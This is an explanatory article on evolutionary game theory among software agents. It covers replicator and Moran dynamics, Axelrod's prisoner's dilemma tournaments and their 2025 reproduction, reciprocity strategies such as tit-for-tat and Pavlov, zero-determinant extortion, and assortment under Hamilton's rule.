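# Evolutionary selection among software agents and the dispositions it favours

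## How a population of programs is put under selection

Evolutionary selection among software agents is a process in which many copies of different programs interact, and the programs that fare well leave more copies than the others. A program here can be anything from a few lines of code to a large language model. The tools for studying the process come from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s to explain why fighting animals so often hold back. The mathematics applies to anything, with or without genes, that multiplies at a rate that depends on its interactions with others, and software can do this. Researchers usually ask which dispositions the process favours. A disposition is a stable tendency in how a program treats others, such as helping or exploiting them.

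*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes a simulation of the whole cycle in a pool of 512 programs. Each program is a finite-state automaton, which has a set of internal states, an action for each state, and a rule for choosing the next state after the opponent moves. Every generation, the simulator pairs the programs at random to play a game in which each side can cooperate or defect. After each round the game continues with probability three quarters, so a pairing lasts four rounds on average. The simulator then replaces the pool with 512 copies, choosing the program for each copy at random with probability proportional to its points. Each new copy has a one in 10,000 chance of a random alteration. Over many generations, the pool's average score rises and falls as cooperation spreads, collapses and returns.

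Skyrms (2010), in the chapter *Evolution*, says that Darwin's account needs variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction. In the simulation, variation comes from random edits to the automata, each of which adds a state, deletes one, changes an action, or redirects a transition. In other experiments, people write the competing programs by hand. Inheritance is easy because a computer copies a file without error, but the designer still has to decide what goes into the copy. In the simulations of *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, a new copy gets its parent's strategy but no record of its parent's past games. Differences in reproduction come from the score and the rule that turns scores into copies.

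### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Two cooperators each get R (the reward), and two defectors each get P (the punishment). If only one player defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that R must exceed the average of T and S. Without it, two players who met repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

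The donation game is the simplest version. To cooperate is to pay a cost that gives the other player a larger benefit, and to defect is to pay nothing. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the player in the left-hand column earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

So T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1. This version is appealing because a player's own choice alone determines how much it gives up, while the other player's choice alone determines how much it receives.

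### Very large populations: the replicator equation

Suppose the population is so large that luck averages out, and that pairing is random. The standard description is then the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978. If x is the share of the population that runs a certain program, f the average payoff of that program and F the average payoff of everyone, then

dx/dt = x (f − F).

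A program's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when its payoff is below it. The rate of change includes the factor x, the program's current share, because only existing copies can make further copies.

Half the population starts out cooperating unconditionally and the other half defecting unconditionally. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and earns 2, and otherwise meets a defector and earns −1, for an average of 0.5. A defector earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The population average is 1. The equation gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so the cooperators' share is falling.

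A single generation is easier to follow in the discrete-step version, where a program's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Fitness is the payoff plus a baseline, set here to 1, the smallest value that keeps fitness from going negative in this game. When cooperators and defectors each make up half the population, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 2.5, so the average is 2. The cooperators' new share is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2, or 37.5 per cent. Over the next three generations, it falls to about 24, 12 and then 3 per cent.

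Cooperators lose ground whatever the starting mix. When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. The gap is always 1 because, under random pairing, both types meet cooperators and receive the benefit of 3 equally often, but only cooperators give up 1. The population's average payoff is 2x, so as selection for higher payoffs makes cooperators rarer, it lowers everyone's payoff, and the average falls from 1 at an even split towards 0.

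Isaac (2008), in *Simulating Evolutionary Games*, produced the same decline with 400 simulated players. They paired off at random, played four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), and then adopted the strategy of whichever player in the pair had scored more. The average payoff started at about 2.25. Within ten such matches, every player was defecting on every move, for a payoff of 1.

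Other games behave differently under the same equation. With two programs, selection may favour whichever is common, so the starting shares determine which one takes over. It may instead favour whichever is rare, so the two settle into a stable mixture. With three programs that each beat one rival and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, the shares can cycle forever without settling.

### Invasion and evolutionary stability

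A program invades when a few copies of it, placed in a population of another program, increase in number. In a large population of cooperators, a single defector earns 3 while the cooperators earn 2, so defection invades. Cooperation does not invade a large population of defectors, because a single cooperator there earns −1 while the defectors earn about 0.

Maynard Smith and Price turned this into a test. Call the program that everyone uses the resident and any rare newcomer the mutant. The resident is evolutionarily stable if, against every possible mutant, one of two things holds:

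- the resident earns more against the resident than the mutant does;
- the two earn the same against the resident, but the resident earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

Unconditional defection passes in the donation game, since 0 is more than −1. Unconditional cooperation fails, since 2 is less than 3.

The test assumes random pairing, and Skyrms points out that it gives the wrong answer when pairing isn't random. If cooperators met only cooperators, a few of them would earn 2 each among defectors earning 0, and they would spread. The test also assumes an infinite population, but any population on a computer is finite.

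### Finite populations: the Moran process

The usual model for a population of fixed size is the Moran process, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. At each step one member copies itself, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. In a population of ten with four cooperators, for example, a cooperator's copy might replace a defector, raising the number of cooperators to five even though defectors were more likely to reproduce. García and van Veelen's simulation replaces the whole generation at once (the Wright–Fisher process), mainly because that runs much faster.

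The selection strength, w, sets how much the game affects reproduction. One common choice defines fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, so the game has no effect at w = 0 and alone determines fitness at w = 1. Negative payoffs can make this fitness negative. In the donation game, a payoff of −1 gives a fitness of 1 − 2w, so w cannot exceed one half. Modellers avoid this limit by making fitness an exponential function of payoff, e^(w × payoff), which is positive for any w. A one-point advantage then makes a program about 10 per cent more likely to reproduce when w is 0.1, and about 150 times as likely when w is 5.

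When two programs earn equal payoffs, their shares of the population change only by chance, a process called neutral drift. If 30 programs in a pool of 100 are copies of one program and the rest are copies of the other, the first will take over with a probability of 30 per cent. A single copy would take over with a probability of 1 per cent. In general, a lone neutral mutant takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. This is the baseline for measuring selection, which favours a mutant's takeover if the probability is higher than 1/N and opposes it if lower.

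Without mutation, the process always ends with one program holding the entire pool, and mutation restarts it. A population of pure cooperators can stay unchanged forever under the replicator equation, which cannot introduce a defector, but one copying error that produces a defector is enough to start cooperation declining.

How much cooperation evolves depends partly on which mutants can appear. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) dropped the usual assumption that any program can mutate into any other with equal chance, and less cooperation evolved in both cases they examined. The designer's choice of starting programs also affects how much evolves. A popular set for the repeated game consists of unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move. Two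 of these three are cooperative, so the set leans towards cooperation before selection begins. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) compared this set with one containing every program that reacts to the opponent's last move, and found that the smaller set overstates how much cooperation evolves. Reciprocity still emerged from the full set, so the bias affects the amount of cooperation more than whether reciprocity evolves.

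### How a finite population leaves a stable state

Under the replicator equation a population of defectors, once there, stays there. In a finite population luck can undo it. The probability that one mutant takes over a population of N is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂) … (gₖ/fₖ)), with k running from 1 to N − 1,

where fᵢ is the mutants' fitness and gᵢ the residents' fitness when there are i mutants. Put the donation game into it, with exponential fitness and w = 0.1. In a population of ten, a lone cooperator takes over from nine defectors about 5 per cent of the time. That is half the neutral figure of 10 per cent, so selection opposes it, but it is far from never. A lone defector among nine cooperators succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population therefore spends a little under a quarter of its time with everyone cooperating,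 in a game where the replicator equation leaves no cooperators at all.

When the population grows to 100, the lone cooperator's chance of taking over drops to about four in a million. Traulsen and Hauert show that, in general, random fluctuations shrink as the population grows, until the replicator equation alone describes the dynamics. The effect of chance depends roughly on the product of population size and selection strength. When this product is well below 1, luck mostly decides the outcome, and when it is well above 1, a disadvantageous mutant has almost no chance of taking over.

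Selection can also help a finite population leave a stable state. One example is a donation game between unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, repeated for ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat loses 1 in the opening round and nothing after that, while the defector gains 3. Both programs are evolutionarily stable by the classical test, because each earns more against a copy of itself than the other program earns against it (20 versus 3 for tit-for-tat, 0 versus −1 for defection). Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat dies out if its share is below 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. A single copy in a population of 100 is well below that threshold, yet in the Moran process with very weak selection (w = 0.001) it takes over about 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral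 program.

*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) showed that, under weak selection in a reasonably large population, selection favours the newcomer's takeover if the dividing line lies below one third. Intuitively, an invader on its way to taking over has, on average, a third of its encounters with its own kind, so its payoff from those encounters matters even though it starts alone. In a very small population, helping a competitor puts a player at too great a disadvantage, because the player is a large part of its rivals' environment and never receives its own help. In a very large population, the early losses are too consistent for chance to overcome. The paper therefore proposed a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations: a single mutant must have lower fitness than the residents, and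 its probability of takeover must also be below 1/N. In this example, defection meets the first requirement but fails the second.

Drift can also end cooperation. In a population of tit-for-tat players everyone cooperates, so an unconditional cooperator earns exactly what they earn, and its share can grow by chance. While unconditional cooperators are rare, a defector does badly. With ten rounds on average, it earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator it meets and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, while the residents earn 20. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 63 per cent of the population, defection invades. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because defectors can invade only after a neutral mutant has spread. They had earlier proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no limit on which programs can arise, every equilibrium is vulnerable to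 indirect invasion. Similar invasions lead from defection back to cooperation, and invasions in both directions account for the swings in their simulation.

### Dispositions and acts

Tit-for-tat and a program that always defects both defect against a defector, so we can infer little about a program from a single act. Selection works on the program because the simulator copies programs, and a program for a repeated game specifies what to do after every history of play it might face.

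In Isaac's code, each player holds a separate "player type", which is a set of three probabilities of defecting on the opening move, after the opponent has cooperated, and after the opponent has defected. When a move is due, the player calls its type, which looks up the opponent's last move and returns an act. If each probability is either 0 or 1, there are eight types, and Isaac started with 50 players of each.

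At the end of that run, all 400 players were defecting on every move, so counting cooperative acts would not have revealed that they held two different strategies. Of these players, 342 would have defected against anybody. The other 58 held a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Their number went from 58 to 57 and back to 58 in the last rounds, which is neutral drift, since the two types earned the same. If a newcomer cooperated, the suspicious type would start cooperating with it in the second round, while the other type would keep defecting. García and van Veelen use the suspicious type as their example of a neutral mutant through which cooperation can return to a population of defectors.

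### Who does the copying

In all of these models, a simulator outside the programs copies them, so they need no ability to reproduce. It adds up their points and applies a rule to fill the pool. Fitness is whatever the designer decides to reward.

That decision can determine the result. In Isaac's tournament, a strategy spreads by outscoring its opponent. Tit-for-tat never does this, because it never defects more often than its opponent, so it can gain ground only when a tie is settled at random. It was extinct by the fifth round. García and van Veelen's rule compares each program with the whole pool, so tit-for-tat can spread without beating anyone, provided it often meets programs that will cooperate with it. Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, which tit-for-tat won, also went by total points. García and Traulsen (2025) likewise observe that the outcome of those tournaments would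 have been very different under a different set-up. A report that selection favoured some disposition is therefore incomplete unless it states the scoring rule.

The alternative is to let the programs copy themselves, as experimenters have done with self-replicating machine code. A program then multiplies only if its own instructions write another copy into memory. Its fitness is the number of working copies it leaves, not a score that someone assigns, and that number can depend on things no payoff table lists, such as how long the program takes to copy itself or whether a neighbour overwrites it halfway through. Mutations can also arise during copying, when an instruction goes wrong.

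In some intermediate designs, each program accumulates points, divides when its total passes a threshold, and is deleted when its points run out. The designer still sets the payoffs and the threshold, but no rule compares one program with another, and the population size can change. The replicator equation can describe any of these arrangements if the population is large and f stands for the actual rate of copying. The designer knows that rate in advance for any mix of programs under an outside scoring rule, but has to measure it by running the programs when they copy themselves.

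## Reciprocity when programs see only past moves

In a single round of the donation game, defection yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Repetition changes this because a program can base its later moves on the opponent's earlier ones, so a program that defects now may receive less help later. The programs in this section have only those past moves to go on. They cannot read an opponent's code, and opponents carry no identifying labels.

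### What another round is worth

Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ. A match then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds when δ is 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 2 per round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. A defector that meets a tit-for-tat player gets 3 in the opening round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat therefore resists defectors as long as

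2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

The threshold of one third is the cost of helping divided by the benefit. A subtler exploiter might defect only every other round, collecting 3, then −1, then 3 again. Its total is (3 − δ)/(1 − δ²), which also exceeds 2/(1 − δ) only when δ is below one third. No other scheme does better, because tit-for-tat responds only to the opponent's last move, which leaves an exploiter few options.

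Getting started among defectors is harder. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, a tit-for-tat player earns 2/(1 − δ) from each of its own kind and −1 from each defector, while a defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 0 otherwise. Tit-for-tat does better when

2x/(1 − δ) − (1 − x) > 3x, which means x > (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.1/1.8, the 1 in 18 from the previous section. It is 1 in 2 when δ is 0.5 and 1 in 198 when δ is 0.99. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, gives the general formula and explains that the value can be so small because, in a long match, tit-for-tat players gain more from a few meetings with each other than they lose to the defectors around them.

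### Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations compare tit-for-tat with a couple of simple rivals. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested it against a wider range of strategies by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the 14 entries played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Some entries were intricate, including one that modelled its opponent statistically and used Bayesian inference to choose its moves. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and had the highest average score.

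Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second round, which drew more than 60, many from computer hobbyists. This time he did not tell the entrants how long the matches would be. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again and won again. Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple, and not designed to outscore its opponent.

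A round robin gives every opponent equal weight, however badly that opponent does. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod reported a rerun of the second tournament in which each program's share of the next generation depended on its score in the current one. Tit-for-tat kept its lead for 1,000 generations. A program by Paul Harrington had come eighth in the original tournament by exploiting weaker entries. In the rerun, its share grew at first, then shrank as the programs it exploited died out.

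No new programs could arise in that rerun. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) introduced new ones with a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds candidate solutions. Each strategy was a string of 70 genes. Sixty-four gave a move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and six supplied an imaginary history to start from. This allows 2⁷⁰ strategies, too many to try one by one. Axelrod began with 20 random strings and scored each against eight programs from the second tournament, chosen because results against them predicted results against the whole field. High scorers then mated, and each offspring took part of its string from each parent, with occasional random changes.

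After 50 generations, most of the 40 runs had produced rules close to tit-for-tat. The evolved rules made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95 per cent of the time. In 11 runs, the typical rule did substantially better by defecting on the first move, and sometimes the second, and using the response to identify its opponent. It then established cooperation with most opponents and exploited the one that could be exploited. Axelrod doubted that these rules were better in general, because they were suited to eight fixed opponents and would have destroyed the basis of their own success in a changing population.

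In ten further runs, the strings played one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few random strategies respond to the other player's moves and defection is the best reply to an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, the scores recovered as reciprocators appeared, which did well with each other and lost little to defectors.

### How much of tit-for-tat's success was the field

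The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran entries to the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some entries use random numbers and Axelrod had played it only once. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won nearly all the others, so Axelrod's single run could have had a different winner. The largest discrepancy was the original runner-up, which dropped to 12th. A bug in its code could carry a count over from one match to the next, and it is unclear whether this had affected Axelrod's results.

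The entrants had read about the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or got along with it. On average the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves, which suited reciprocating strategies. Knight and colleagues tested how far tit-for-tat's win depended on this mix of programs by adding newcomers from an open-source library of strategies, one to four at a time, in every possible combination. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of these tournaments, depending on the number of newcomers. The original entries still made up most of the field, which made tit-for-tat hard to displace.

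In a tournament of all 272 strategies combined, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, which came 16th, ahead of tit-for-tat. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has ways out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile, and if so, it starts defecting. Automated training produced 11 of the 15 programs ranked above it. The winner is an evolved lookup table that picks its move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake," Knight wrote in *A new preprint* (2025), a post about the work.

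The same caution applies to the new winners. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained them to score well against the library's own strategies, which make up most of the 272, so they suit their field as tit-for-tat suited Axelrod's. Against strong opponents they resemble tit-for-tat, since they don't defect first and they retaliate quickly against defection, but they also exploit weak opponents.

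### When everyone knows which round is the last

Tit-for-tat's defence against defectors depends on the chance of another round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, a defection there can't be punished, so both should defect. Their moves in round 100 then don't depend on what happens in round 99, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

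A 2011 contest among readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, shows how far the results of selection match this argument. Matches lasted exactly 100 rounds, with payoffs of 7, 4, 1 and 0. The organiser received 21 distinct strategies, added a random one, and ran a round robin. He then filled a pool with 90 copies of each, paired them at random, and set each strategy's number of copies in the next generation according to the points it scored.

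By the sixth generation the unconditional defector had died out, along with the random program and one that used its moves to build a statistical model of its opponent. Programs that tried to recognise their own copies also did badly, as the next section discusses. Programs that never defected first were at a disadvantage too, and none of them reached the top five of the round robin. A program that retaliated against defection, and defected in the last two rounds, won both events.

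One hundred generations were too few for the pool to settle. In a longer run, with 11 extra strategies from readers of the organiser's blog, the two leaders both defected from round 99. Second Chance, a program ranked below them, mostly played tit-for-tat and defected from round 98. When two copies of the leader played each other, each earned 98 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 394. Second Chance cooperated with the leader for 97 rounds, then earned 7 in the 98th and 1 in each of the last two, for a total of 397, while the leader earned 390. Two copies of Second Chance earned 391 each against each other, more than the leader earned against Second Chance, so the leader could not regain its place. After 1,000 generations, Second Chance had 1,374 copies and its two surviving rivals had 625 between them.

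A program that started defecting in round 97 would presumably have beaten Second Chance in the same way, but nobody had entered one and the simulation had no mutation to produce one, so the unravelling could go no further. The programs' own limits can also stop it. García and van Veelen point out that an automaton with too few internal states cannot count to the last round, so cooperation can survive even in a match of known length.

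### The cycle

When the game's ending is uncertain and mutants keep appearing, the population cycles rather than moving in a single direction. Cooperation ends as the previous section described, when enough unconditional cooperators have drifted into a tit-for-tat population for defectors to invade.

A population of defectors can return to cooperation directly if tit-for-tat happens to reach its threshold of 1 in 18, but this is unlikely in a large population with short matches. An easier route is through suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and so can drift upwards among defectors. In García and van Veelen's example, a program that cooperates twice before it starts copying can then invade. Against a suspicious player it loses 1 in the opening round, then both cooperate, for a total of 17 over an average match. Against an unconditional defector it loses 1.9. It spreads once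 the suspicious type makes up about 10 per cent of the population, even without a cluster of its own kind.

In García and van Veelen's simulations, indirect invasions, which depend on drift of this sort, made up more than 80 per cent of the moves from one equilibrium to another in populations above 500, and as much as 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

### What mistakes do

So far every program has done exactly what its rule prescribes. If moves occasionally come out wrong, tit-for-tat does badly against its own copies. Suppose Ann and Bob both run it and Ann defects by accident. In the next round Bob retaliates while Ann, copying Bob's last move, cooperates. Then Ann retaliates while Bob cooperates, and they keep alternating until another mistake occurs. That second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lock both into defection. Over a long enough match, however rare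 the mistakes are, the pair ends up spending half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player then averages 1 per round instead of the 2 it would have had without mistakes.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by occasionally ignoring a defection. Sigmund notes that the forgiveness has to be random because an opponent could exploit a regular pattern. If the program forgives one defection in three, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Defectors invade if the forgiveness rate is above two thirds. In a long match, an unconditional defector gets 3 each time its opponent forgives, so it averages 3q at a forgiveness rate of q, while generous players average about 2 among themselves.

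Another repair is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and changes it after 0 or −1, so it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. If one of two such programs defects by accident, it gets 3 and defects again, while the other gets −1 and switches to defection. Both then get 0, so both return to cooperation in the next round.

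Pavlov also prevents the drift toward unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3 and keeps defecting, because it repeats any move that brings a high payoff. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than Pavlov players and cannot accumulate. Pavlov is weaker against unconditional defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round. A defector then averages 1.5, which is still less than the 2 that Pavlov players earn from each other, so it cannot invade. It could invade if the helper lost more than half of what the recipient gained. Pavlov cannot invade a population of defectors by itself either, because it averages −0.5 against them. It depends on a harsher retaliator, such as tit-for-tat, to reduce their numbers first.

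In a third variant, contrite tit-for-tat, a program keeps track of which player is at fault. After defecting by accident, it accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. This handles mistakes in making a move, but not mistakes in reading the other player's move. If a program wrongly records a defection by the other player, the two keep punishing each other because each has the other recorded as at fault.

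The tournaments partly support this. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 per cent of moves at random in the second tournament, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program, which had ways to escape mutual punishment, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In the large field, some of the original entries also did better with noise than without it. The best of them came fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the 1980 entrants, who would probably have made their programs more forgiving if Axelrod had warned them about errors.

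### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a program playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does, while remembering only the last round. Researchers had studied the game for three decades without noticing this. Press and Dyson called such programs zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. The troubling ones are the extortioners, which ensure that they get the larger share of any gain.

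For the donation game, consider a program that cooperates

- with probability 0.8 after both cooperated,
- with probability 0.3 after it alone cooperated,
- with probability 0.5 after the opponent alone cooperated,
- never after both defected.

Over a very long match, let m be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, s the share in which only the extortioner cooperates, and t the share in which only the opponent cooperates. The extortioner cooperates in a share m + s of all rounds. By its rule, that share must also equal 0.8m + 0.3s + 0.5t, so 2m + 7s = 5t. The extortioner earns an average of 2m − s + 3t per round and the opponent earns 2m + 3s − t. Subtracting twice the opponent's payoff from the extortioner's gives −2m − 7s + 5t, which is zero. The extortioner therefore earns exactly twice what its opponent earns, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

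An opponent that wants more for itself can only get it by cooperating more, and the extortioner gains two points for each one. A generous counterpart turns the relation around. With probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 in the same four situations, a program guarantees that it falls short of the cooperative payoff of 2 by twice as much as its opponent does. It takes the larger share of any loss. These are the average payoffs per round in long matches for the program on the left:

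| | Cooperator | Generous | Extortioner | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 1.14 | −1 |
| **Generous** | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| **Extortioner** | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner never does worse than its opponent, but it earns nothing against its own copies. Each is built to earn twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn zero. As the extortioner spreads, it meets its copies more often. Among unconditional cooperators it at first earns 2.29 to their 2, but once it makes up a fifth of the population the two earn the same and it stops growing. In a population of extortioners, a lone cooperator earns 1.14 while the extortioners earn nothing from one another, so cooperation invades.

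*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) describes extortioners as catalysts that help a population out of defection but prevail only if the population is small. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) likewise found that coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones. The exception was a version with extra information that let it recognise opponents using the same strategy and so avoid ruinous matches against them.

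The generous program loses its matches against defectors and extortioners, but defectors earn only 0.86 against it and extortioners 1.33, while generous programs earn 2 against each other. It can also invade a population of extortioners, because it earns 0.67 against them and they earn 0 against each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) showed that generous strategies of this family resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can displace any uncooperative strategy in the family. When evolution could draw on the full set of strategies for the game, selection still favoured the generous ones out of proportion to their number.

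The table shows why tiny populations are an exception. With one extortioner and one generous player, the extortioner earns 1.33 and the generous player 0.67. With a second generous player, all three average 1.33, because the generous players also play each other. With four or more players, the generous ones average more than the extortioner.

In Harper and colleagues' tournament of 176 strategies (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), the strategies that won the most matches were again not the ones that scored the most points. The unconditional defector beat about 162 of its 175 opponents, and one extortioner beat about 151. The best of the top scorers won only 48 matches, and tit-for-tat won none.

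Extortion succeeds against an opponent that learns to give in. An evolving program doesn't learn during a match, but people might. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with extortionate or generous co-players. The extortioners outscored every human they met but earned less than the generous players did, because people withheld full cooperation even though this reduced their own earnings. In a later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortioners earned more than generous players when play went on long enough and the participants knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortioners then earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Participants may have seen no point in punishing a machine. This implies that extortion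 among programs depends on opponents adapting while the extortioner doesn't. Copying programs according to their success soon ends that situation in a single large population.

### Why nothing is strictly stable, and what is left

Tit-for-tat looked stable by Maynard Smith and Price's test in the previous section only because its sole rival was unconditional defection. Once every program for the repeated game is allowed, none passes. When a program plays copies of itself, some situations never arise, so there is always a mutant that would act differently only in those situations. Two tit-for-tat players never defect against each other, for example, so a program that cooperates even after a defection does just as well among them. The mutant earns the same as the resident against both residents and other mutants, but the resident passes the test only if the mutant earns less against one or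 the other.

A weaker requirement is neutral stability, under which a rare mutant may do as well as the resident but not better. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that the repeated game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, some cooperative and some not, so this requirement rules out very little. If a strategy must also withstand indirect invasion, none qualifies, at least when matches are long enough. García and van Veelen's proof of this covers every deterministic rule, including rules that no computer could carry out, so more memory or computing power doesn't help a program meet the requirement.

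Strategies still differ in how large an invasion they can withstand. Bendor and Swistak proposed this as the measure of robustness, and conditional cooperators such as tit-for-tat score highest on it. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat population recovers as long as invading defectors make up less than 17/18 of the total, whereas a population of defectors gives way once tit-for-tat reaches 1/18. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) extends the idea to invasions by arbitrary mixtures of strategies in a game where players can make mistakes.

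Mistakes also make another kind of stability possible. If moves sometimes go wrong, every situation eventually comes up, and differences between rules that had no effect before start to affect payoffs. Sigmund calls a rule a norm if it is the best reply to its own copy in every situation, including those that only an accident brings about. Tit-for-tat is not a norm, because after its copy defects by accident, retaliating yields 3 and then −1 over the next two rounds, while letting the defection pass yields 2 and 2. Pavlov is a norm when the helper gives up less than half of what the recipient gains, and contrite tit-for-tat is also a norm. But there are a great many norms, and Sigmund thought it difficult to predict which of them selection would favour.

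The latest evidence on whether a population as a whole keeps cooperating is more favourable than the cycles suggest, though this is a separate question from whether a particular program can hold its place. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated programs that remember one or two rounds and occasionally make errors, playing endless matches in populations of up to 100,000. Populations of 100 swung between cooperation and defection when the cost of helping was high. With 1,000 players, strong selection, and between 0.5 and 5 per cent of players switching to a random new strategy each generation, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation stayed high even when the cost of helping was 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

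Cooperation in these simulations again usually broke down through a drift towards leniency. A large population with plenty of mutation contains many different reciprocators at once, which slows the drift. Mutation also shortens the spells of defection by producing retaliators sooner, so cooperation persists even as individual strategies come and go. García and van Veelen's swings occurred at a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, and below that rate Nowak's populations of 1,000 also spent more time defecting than cooperating. Too much mutation, however, overwhelms selection. Nowak also favoured new strategies with probabilities near 0 or 1, and cooperation became much less common when he drew them evenly from the whole range.

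## Meeting and recognising one's own kind

Repetition protects cooperators because a program can respond to a defection in the next round. Cooperators can also do well in a single round if they receive more help than defectors do. This happens under assortment, the tendency of programs to meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. It also happens when programs meet at random but recognise their own kind and help only them.

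### How much assortment cooperation needs

The biologist Alan Grafen proposed a simple model of assortment in 1979. A program meets its own kind with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Let x be the share of cooperators. In the donation game a cooperator earns 2 from its own kind and 3x − 1 on average from a random partner, which comes to 2r + (1 − r)(3x − 1). A defector earns nothing from its own kind and 3x on average from a random partner, which comes to (1 − r)3x. The cooperator's advantage is

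2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1.

Cooperators therefore do better than defectors when 3r exceeds 1, whatever the share x of cooperators.

The result follows from who meets whom. A cooperator's partner is another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner is a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, which the economist Theodore Bergstrom called the index of assortativity, as Sobkowicz explains in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*. A cooperator loses 1 for certain and gets an extra chance r of receiving 3, so cooperators do better when r is above one third. Biologists call the general condition, that r times the recipient's gain must exceed the cooperator's loss, Hamilton's rule. Tit-for-tat had the same threshold against defectors, with the chance of another round in place of r.

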